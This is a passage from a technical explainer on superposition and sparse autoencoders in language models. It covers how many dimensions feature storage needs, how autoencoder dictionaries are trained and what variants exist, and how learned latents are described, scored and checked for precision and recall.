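Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the 120-degree arrangement each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. The measured shares clustered at a few values: ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. The groups tended to lie at right angles to each other, which kept interference within each group. When a feature's sparsity or importance changed, the network often switched suddenly between dropping it, letting it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with equally important features and distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network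 stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full superposition, in which it stores them all.

Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and probably peculiar to their setup, but they were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks. However, they supplied the sparse features and trained the networks to copy them. Their results show that networks can learn superposition through gradient descent and benefit from it when such features exist, but not that next-token prediction creates such features. Researchers also still dispute how much of the polysemanticity of neurons in language models is due to superposition.

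### How many dimensions are enough

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse lists from few measurements, gives a rough count. Let m be the number of features in stock and k the largest number active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical result that, for suitably chosen directions,

d ≈ C · k · log(m/k)

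dimensions suffice to recover every list with at most k active features exactly, where C is a constant that the result leaves unspecified. The decoder has to know the directions. Among all the lists of coefficients that would produce the observed vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

For k = 50 and m = 1,000,000, k ln(m/k) is 50 × ln(20,000), or about 495. If C were 4, the number of dimensions needed would be about 2,000, which is still an ordinary width for a language model. The next table leaves C out.

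| Active at once (k) | In stock (m) | k · ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 495 |
| 50 | 2,000,000 | 530 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 921 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 990 |
| 300 | 34,000,000 | 3,491 |

The last row uses the upper figures from the sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Doubling the total number of features, m, while k stays at 50 requires only 35 more dimensions, but doubling k, the number active at once, nearly doubles the dimensions needed. This dependence on k limits the exponential growth that people often associate with superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that if every feature has the same fixed chance of being active, k grows along with m. A second million features as common as the first million would raise k to 100 and double the dimensions needed. A model can add features with almost no extra dimensions only if they are so rare that k hardly changes.

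The smallest-sum decoder is also more powerful than anything a single layer does. A layer reads its input mostly through dot products, so Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed if each feature has one fixed reading direction and the error must stay below ε for every possible set of k active features. The number needed grows nearly as k². In some sets, all k features have small overlaps of the same sign with another feature's reading direction, so their errors add up. To keep the total below ε even then, their construction keeps each overlap below ε/k. With k = 50, a million features, an error of ½ and random directions, the formula in their proof gives more than 600,000 dimensions. Better-chosen directions could reduce that number, but they prove that every linear scheme requires nearly quadratic growth, and that adding a bias and an activation function makes little difference.

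That guarantee covers the worst possible inputs, but a model only has to handle the inputs it receives. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of active features and random directions. The overlaps then mostly cancel, and about k·log m dimensions suffice. With a million features, 50 of them active, and no noise, the formula gives about 7,600 dimensions if every reading must be within ½ of its true value 99 percent of the time. For on-off features, a cut-off at ½ would then separate active from inactive. The bound is cautious, so fewer dimensions would probably suffice. A large model could therefore plausibly read a million features with simple dot products, provided that the overlaps are unrelated to which features occur together.

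The direction used to write a feature into the vector can also differ from the one used to read it. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose writing directions overlap. If each feature's reading direction is at right angles to the other's writing direction, both can be read exactly. Only the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction has to be small. Two concepts with similar directions in a dictionary may therefore still be easy for the model to separate.

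### Word senses in a single vector

Researchers applied this kind of decomposition to text well before today's language models. Word embeddings, such as those from the programs word2vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They proposed that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

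v(tie) ≈ α1·v(tie, clothing) + α2·v(tie, match) + α3·v(tie, fasten) + ...

They proved that each weight should equal the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense, under a simplified model of text in which a slowly drifting topic determines which words are likely.

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" tested whether an ambiguous word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses. The experiment created ambiguous words by replacing both words in each of several random pairs with one new token throughout Wikipedia, then training vectors for the new tokens. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vectors and the predicted sums was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7, which is high for 300-dimensional vectors.

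Many different sums would give the same vector for "tie", so Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by allowing each word at most five directions from a dictionary of about 2,000 shared by all words. This is sparse coding, the same decomposition as in the claim about activation vectors. One of the directions for "tie" was close to "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat", another to "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser", and a third to "wires" and "cables". The fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", was a mistake, as the last one or two directions for a word often were. About 100 of the 2,000 directions had no clear meaning.

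For each word, they also gave the method 20 lists of related words. Some lists described true senses of the word, and the rest described senses of other words. When the method picked four lists per word, 65 percent of its choices were correct and it found 75 percent of the true senses, which is roughly how well non-native English speakers did. However, the dictionary was too coarse to separate every sense, so the scoring also used the original word vectors.

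This was good early evidence that a sparse dictionary with more elements than the space has dimensions can recover meaningful parts. But the vector for "tie" combines the word's senses by averaging over many texts, and any one sentence usually uses only one of them. The components of an activation vector are supposed to be present at the same time, so interference between them matters much more.

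### When concepts occur together

Most of these results assume that features occur independently, but in real text "Christmas" makes "December" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that such correlations change the geometry even in their small networks. With enough room, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions. With less room they ended up side by side, and with less still they merged into one direction halfway between them. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

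In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as prepositions. They represented each stretch of text as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words it contains. They then trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these lists. They call this setup Bag-of-Words Superposition.

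Interference can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network has one dimension for both "December" and "Christmas" and gives each a weight of 0.71. If both words are present, the activation is 1.42, and multiplying by 0.71 gives a correct reading of about 1 for each. Half of each word's reading comes from the other word. Separate directions would need two dimensions and twice the total squared weight. Many developers train networks with weight decay, which penalises large squared weights and so favours the shared dimension. But sharing gives wrong readings when only one of the words is present. In a text about Christmas in July, an example that Vompa uses, the readings for "Christmas" and "December" would both be ½, when they should be 1 and 0.

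The trained networks did something similar on a larger scale. With 200 dimensions, related words such as verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clusters of similar directions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", but when all twelve months appeared together, as they might in a table of dates, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. (Circles can also arise when a network computes with a continuous quantity, which is a separate matter from superposition.)

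The clearest case was "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the list, but in real texts the reconstruction explained over half of its variation. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out texts that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias still prevented most false readings. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy, and another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder. More than half the vocabulary was in neither group, presumably because the network didn't reconstruct those words well enough.

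The dimension counts above are therefore less reliable for methods that look for independent features. Vompa's bound relies on the overlaps between directions being unrelated to which features are active together. In these networks, words that appear in the same text have the most similar directions, so their interference adds up instead of cancelling. This helps the network rebuild typical texts but makes a single readout harder to interpret. A high reading for "Beatles" partly reflects the surnames in the text, so a researcher checking whether the word itself is present would have to account for the rest of the text.

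Correlation also limits which components any method can recover. Once two features have merged into one direction, no dictionary can separate them, because the vector no longer contains the difference between them. Peng and colleagues note that even if two features keep separate directions, no method could separate them if they occurred together in every text of the training data. Their basic recovery result requires that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other. A second result extends it to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as tennis always occurs with a general one such as sport. So in theory, ordinary correlation doesn't rule out recovering the features. But the texts used to train a dictionary should include unusual combinations, or the dictionary may learn one component for "December" and "Christmas" together.

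The right components are also less obvious. The inputs to these networks were individual words, but a few directions for topics such as music or the seasons might describe much of the compressed vector more simply than 10,000 directions for words. A sparse autoencoder that found a "Beatles songs and members" latent in such a network might describe the vector accurately but miss the words that went into it. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that merging correlated features is a failure only if the aim was to keep them separate. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their networks to test sparse autoencoders, since the true inputs are known, but have not yet done so.

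## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A decoder can recover feature values from a vector that combines many features only if it has the feature directions. Nobody knows these directions for a language model, so a method has to learn both the directions and the values from the activation vectors alone. This problem is called dictionary learning. It is older than transformers, and some of the best-known early work on it used photographs.

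### From photographs to transformers

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the outside world accurately while keeping as few neurons active as possible. As *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts, Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned this idea into an optimisation problem, which they published in 1996. They treated each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary, and looked for the dictionary that minimised

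reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

λ sets how much accuracy to give up in exchange for fewer and smaller weights. The standard procedure, which *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* also uses, alternates between finding the best weights for fixed patterns and improving the patterns for fixed weights. Olshausen and Field's learned patterns were short edges, each with its own position and angle, much like those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The objective contained no information about edges or brains, so this gives some reason to hope that sparsity can lead to meaningful parts without labels.

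In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer, using all its layers at once. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built on that report. At about the same time, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on their one-layer model.

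Classical methods solve a separate optimisation problem for every vector, which is too slow for billions of them. An SAE's encoder computes all of a vector's coefficients in one step. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and also preferred the SAE because a very powerful method might find features that the model's own layers could never access, whereas an SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer and should have similar limits.

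The quick encoder loses some accuracy. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fixed the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then searched for better activations. The reconstructions improved noticeably, so the encoder had not found the best activations even for the latents it had selected.

### One training step

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text, without changing its weights, and record the activation vector at one chosen place in the model for every token. They usually rescale the vectors to a standard average length. Some also discard outliers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, left out extremely long vectors, many of which came from the first token of a text.

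The encoder then computes one number for each of the M latents:

u = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

Each row of the matrix W_enc is the direction along which one latent reads the vector, and the two b's are learned constants. A sparsity rule turns most of these numbers into zeros. In the original design the rule is a ReLU, so z_i = max(u_i, 0). The decoder adds up the active latents:

x̂ = b_dec + z_1·a_1 + z_2·a_2 + ... + z_M·a_M

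The directions a_i are the columns of a second matrix, W_dec, and they make up the dictionary. Finally, the loss compares the sum with the original vector and charges for the activations:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_M)

Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder. Most later SAEs start with matching directions but train them separately, which makes sense if the decoder directions overlap.

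In an invented example, the input has two dimensions and the autoencoder has four latents. The input is x = (3, 0.5), each latent's reading and writing directions are equal, b_dec is zero, and every encoder bias is −1.

| Latent | Direction | u | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 − 1 = −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 0 |

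The reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 1.2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.72, 0.96). It misses x by (0.28, −0.46), a squared error of 0.29. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.32, for a total loss of 0.61.

Gradient descent now moves each active direction towards the part that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to the latent's activation. With a step size of 0.05, the first direction moves from (1, 0) to (1.056, −0.092), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.996, −0.087). Latents 3 and 4 had zero activations, so this vector doesn't change their directions. In practice, each update averages over a batch of vectors. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used batches of 4,096 to train a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models.

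Without this rescaling, training could double every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the activations any sparser. Templeton and colleagues instead prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The example vector has two active latents. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions, M/d, which is two here. Bricken and colleagues tried expansion factors from 1 to 256.

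Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average vector x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of |x − x̂|²) / (mean of |x − x̄|²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Many papers instead report 1 minus this score, called the "fraction of variance unexplained".

This score can be very misleading, because in many language models a few enormous values put most of the variation along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score even if it does poorly on everything else, so an explained variance near 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how the variance is spread. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the rest is the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − w. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*,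 Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

A latent that stops activating is called dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2 percent of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, and 65 percent in their dictionary of 34 million. Dead latents rarely recover because, as the worked example shows, a latent with zero activation gets no update. However, the 10-million-token test could also count a latent as dead when it represents something that comes up only once in 50 million tokens.

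Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents so that they would respond to vectors the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues added a second loss, which trains dead latents to predict the part of each vector that the active latents failed to reconstruct. They also set each latent's writing direction equal to its reading direction at the start of training. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of their latents died. With them, only 7 percent died in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

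### Changes to the sparsity rule

The L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of activations, is a substitute for limiting the number of active latents, which is what researchers want. They can't minimize that number directly with gradient descent because a tiny change in an activation usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means it makes activations too small. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction and its correct activation is 3. If the SAE gives it an activation of z, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, that is 2.5, so the SAE understates the component even though its direction is right. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the activations of their ReLU SAEs, the values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down.

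One remedy is the Gated SAE, which uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. Barez and colleagues give the equations.

*TopK* drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values of u for each token, setting the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly. On the example vector, with k = 1 and no encoder bias, latent 1 keeps its full value of 3. The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 0.25, lower than the ReLU version's error with two active latents. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed vectors better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size.

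The L1 penalty usefully discourages reconstructions in which latents partly cancel, and TopK does not. The vector (5, 0) is 5 times the direction (1, 0), but it is also 4.17·(0.6, 0.8) + 4.17·(0.6, −0.8), where the second coordinates cancel. The L1 penalty is smaller for the first version, which has a total activation of 5 instead of 8.33. TopK does not penalise large activations, so its loss is the same for both as long as k is at least 2. Delisle and Tan argue that this is why TopK SAEs reconstruct a model's dominant direction from different sets of partly cancelling latents in different runs.

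TopK gives every token the same number of latents, k, although a comma early in a text probably needs fewer than the last word of a dense paragraph. *BatchTopK*, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n vectors, so some vectors get more than k latents and others fewer. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number ranged from one to more than 80, with many of the lowest counts on the marker that begins each text. After training, a single cut-off replaces the comparison within a batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

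*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. In the example, an ordinary ReLU would need a bias of about −2.2 to set latent 2 to zero, and the same bias on latent 1 would cut its activation from 3 to 0.8. A threshold of 2.5 sets latent 2 to zero and leaves latent 1 at 3. The loss directly penalizes the number of active latents. Because this count provides no useful gradient, training uses an approximation based on values very close to the threshold.

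McDougall and colleagues used a sparsity penalty that depends on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. They added a separate penalty for latents that activate too often. When this second penalty was strong enough, it removed every latent active on more than a tenth of tokens.

Neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU is clearly better. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but BatchTopK's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents.

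*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, such as one from the first 1,000 latents, one from the first 4,000, and one from all of them. The first group has to produce a reasonable reconstruction alone, which encourages it to cover common, general components and leave details to later latents. McDougall and colleagues also used this kind of training, so a modern SAE may combine several of these changes.

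### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparsity rule and decoder, but it takes the input x of an MLP block and is trained to predict the block's output y. The reconstruction term becomes |y − ŷ|². Each latent then represents one part of the block's computation, with an input condition that activates it and an effect on the output. If the attention weights are also held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on the input to a later one is linear, which makes chains of latents much easier to trace.

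Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b

Replacing the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M with each method's estimate, using 32,768 latents with 32 active, raised the model's prediction loss by 1.10 percent for an SAE, 1.23 percent for a plain transcoder and 0.73 percent for a skip transcoder. Descriptions of latents from both kinds of transcoder also scored higher in automated tests than descriptions of SAE latents. But the skip path uses a dense matrix, and whatever passes through it is no longer part of the sparse sum, so the improvement in accuracy can't be credited to sparse components alone.

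Crosscoders deal with repetition between layers. Separate SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn many of the same components. A crosscoder reads the vectors from several layers together and gives each latent a single activation but a separate direction for each layer:

x̂ at layer ℓ = b^(ℓ) + z_1·a_1^(ℓ) + ... + z_M·a_M^(ℓ)

A latent for tennis could then have slightly different directions at layers 10 and 20 and still count as one component. Researchers can also combine vectors from two models, such as a base model and its chat version, to see which latents the models share.

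In the "weakly causal" crosscoders of Gemma Scope 2, each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so information from later layers can't help reconstruct earlier ones. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of many MLP blocks from their inputs. These took so much compute to train that McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

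### How large the dictionaries are

Recent dictionaries typically have tens of thousands to a million latents, of which between 10 and a few hundred are active on a token.

| Work | Language model | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | under 300 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16 to 64 |
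| McDougall and colleagues (residual stream) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each vector has 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has about 64,000 latents, an expansion factor of 16. With 50 latents active, fewer than one in a thousand contributes to any vector. Both the Gemma and Qwen suites include many SAEs for base models, so they can provide fairly direct evidence about next-token prediction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that both suites were trained on their companies' private training text. Its own SAEs, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, were trained on a public dataset, which makes them easier to reproduce.

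The amount of training text varies even more than the number of latents. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 65,536 latents on 108 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, in four passes. Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion tokens, Paulo and colleagues 8 billion, and Gao and colleagues 40 billion for their largest dictionary, which was trained on GPT-4's activations. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 11 times in the smallest dataset and 4,000 times in the largest. An autoencoder can hardly learn a reliable direction from 11 examples, so when a rare concept is missing from a dictionary trained on so little text, that is very weak evidence that the language model lacks it.

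Adding latents reduces the reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active latents, it predicts that a dictionary of 16 million latents would leave about 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and that this figure would level off at about 20 percent no matter how many more were added. That floor is an extrapolation and can't be a strict mathematical limit, because an unlimited dictionary could give every possible vector its own latent. But it suggests that, with this training method and so few active latents, enlarging the dictionary would not soon produce an accurate reconstruction.

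### What the objective rewards

Training favors a latent if it reduces the squared reconstruction error enough to justify the activation penalty it adds or the place it takes among a limited number of active latents. The loss doesn't measure whether a person could describe the latent or whether the model's later layers read it.

The sparsest description is sometimes not the one a person would choose. Suppose sport and tennis have directions s and t of length 1 at right angles, general sports texts have the vector s, and tennis texts have s + t. A dictionary containing s and t uses two latents with a total activation of 2 to represent a tennis text. A dictionary containing s and a single "sporting tennis" direction, (s + t)/√2, uses one latent with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct the vectors exactly, but the second is sparser, and its sport latent does not activate on tennis texts.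 Researchers call this absorption, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) found it in a small artificial example even with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty.

In practice, though, Templeton and colleagues found that latents tended to be more interpretable when the training loss was lower. They consider the loss a useful but imperfect proxy for interpretability, provided λ is chosen sensibly.

The squared error also counts an error of a given size the same in every direction, whether it changes the model's next word or has no effect on it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's vectors with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the usual score for recovered prediction loss was 98.2 percent, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The score overstates the quality of the reconstructions because its baseline is deleting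 the residual stream vector, which raises the loss so much.

McDougall and colleagues partly addressed this for a few of their SAEs. After ordinary training, they briefly trained these SAEs further with an extra loss term that measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's output probabilities. This favors reconstructions that preserve what matters for prediction. But the term is computed from the whole reconstruction, so a latent can lower it without corresponding to any separate component the model uses.

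The second phase also weakens one test of the claim. Bricken and colleagues note that ordinary SAE training doesn't use a latent's effect on the output, so researchers can use those effects as an independent check on the dictionary. The check is less independent for SAEs that have gone through the second phase, because they were trained partly to produce a good match between reconstruction and output.

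## What the learned dictionaries contain

A trained sparse autoencoder has thousands or millions of unlabeled latents. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect texts that activate it, look for what the texts share and write a short description. A person can do this for a few hundred latents, and a language model describes the rest. Researchers then need a way to tell which descriptions are good.

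### How a description gets a score

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual scoring method for neurons in 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to latents. A language model reads snippets of text on which the latent is active and writes a description. A model then reads new snippets, without seeing the true activations, and uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for an uninformative description.

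GPT-4's descriptions of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries varied widely in score. "The letter W and words beginning with it" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" was no help, with a score of −0.11.

The score depends heavily on which snippets are used for testing. Many polysemantic units seem to have a single meaning in the texts that activate them most, but not in those that activate them weakly. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew half of their test snippets from across each latent's full activation range.

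Descriptions that are too broad are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "all instances of 'stop'" still scored well. To use invented numbers, suppose the latent is active on one token in 10,000, while "stop" makes up one token in 1,000. On ordinary text, nine out of ten activations predicted from the description would be wrong. But a test with 500 active tokens and 500 random ones would contain about 500 correct predictions of activation and, on average, only 0.5 false positives. Tests like this are worse at detecting the problem when the latent is rarer.

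The model that writes the descriptions can also mistake formatting in its prompt for part of the text. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe 36,864 latents from an MLP layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each latent, GPT-5 mini was given the 16 contexts with the strongest activations, with double angle brackets around the active token. Many of the descriptions are plausible, such as keyboard shortcuts, sentence endings and the verb "click" in software instructions, but several treat the angle brackets as part of the text. Another description covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes" and "nasal", so that latent seems polysemantic. The paper built a tool for browsing the descriptions and did not score them, so they give only a first impression of what the dictionary contains.

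### From one layer to GPT-4

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 established that many latents have recognisable meanings.

| Work | Language model | Purely pretrained? | Vectors | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Yes | MLP activations | 4,096 in the main analysis |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Yes | Mainly residual stream | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison |
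| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | No | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | GPT-2 small yes, GPT-4 unclear | Residual stream, late layers | Up to 16 million |

The only blind human ratings among these come from Bricken and colleagues, one of whom rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater scored how confident they were in an explanation, how well it fitted the activating texts and the next tokens the unit promoted, and how specific it was. To include weak activations, they separately scored samples from different parts of each unit's activation range. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

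This is a large difference, but it rests on a single rater who was involved in the project. The analysis also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were dead or almost never active. Automated scores, with Anthropic's Claude as both describer and judge, agreed that latents were easier to explain than neurons. (Newer work disputes how poor neurons really are.)

Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with residual stream coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They scored 150 directions of each kind per layer. Latents scored much higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The scoring method may partly explain this decline, because the best description of a late latent is often the token it makes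 more likely, and the describing model was given only the texts that activate the latent.

Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a description of a latent or neuron and asked which tokens that latent or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

The latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet were more abstract. Templeton and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It had the highest average activation of any latent in each translation. It was also active on images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

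They tested their description of another latent by looking for counterexamples. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. The same misspelling in an English sentence didn't activate it, which ruled out typos in general. It also responded to division by zero and invalid function inputs, so "errors in code" is the best description. A third latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the adding, which no list of words could account for.

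Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear or interesting. They also used Claude 3 Opus to write and test descriptions of 100 random latents from the 1-million dictionary and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. This comparison is better evidence about the typical latent, but it doesn't estimate how many latents have clear meanings.

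The results for GPT-4 were more mixed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presents latents such as one for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed, but reports that many of the 16 million latents have no clear pattern or sometimes activate on text unrelated to their usual concept. Gao and colleagues add that a large share of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

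The researchers also searched for concepts they expected to find. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging sentiment or identifying a language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The best latents predicted the answers better than the best coordinates of the residual stream, and they improved as SAE training went on, even though the SAE never saw the labels. This result is useful because the researchers chose the concepts first, so they could not invent a meaning after seeing the texts.

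### Which concepts are missing

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents. They also checked 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often its name occurred in the training text. The chance was even for a concept that occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of latents that aren't dead. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

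A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Precision and recall

A latent can fail to match its description through low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. Studies that look only at activating texts measure precision but not recall.

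Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script is a good case because the characters themselves show whether a token belongs to the script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. In a million tokens, then, about 1,300 are in Arabic script. If we suppose that the latent is active on 1,000 tokens, the counts are:

| | Arabic script | Other text |
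|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 810 | 190 |
| Latent inactive | 490 | 998,510 |

Precision is 810/1,000, or 81 percent, and recall is 810/1,300, or 62 percent. The precision was measured, but the recall depends on the invented total. The latent is wrongly active on only 0.02 percent of other text, but because the concept is so rare, almost one in five of its activations is a false alarm.

Counting only strong activations raises precision but lowers recall. The measured precision was 25 percent when the latent was barely active and 98 percent for activations above 5. If 400 of the 1,000 activations were above 5, they would include 392 tokens of Arabic script, and recall would fall to 30 percent.

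The tokens that the latent misses tend to activate other latents. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, it missed the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") five times, and a different Arabic-script latent was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent responds to the second while another latent responds to the first. Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern with apostrophes, where one latent responds to some of them and others respond to the ones in "we'll" and "don't". The dictionary as a whole can therefore have good recall for a concept that no single latent covers, but someone who monitors only one latent would miss much of the relevant text.

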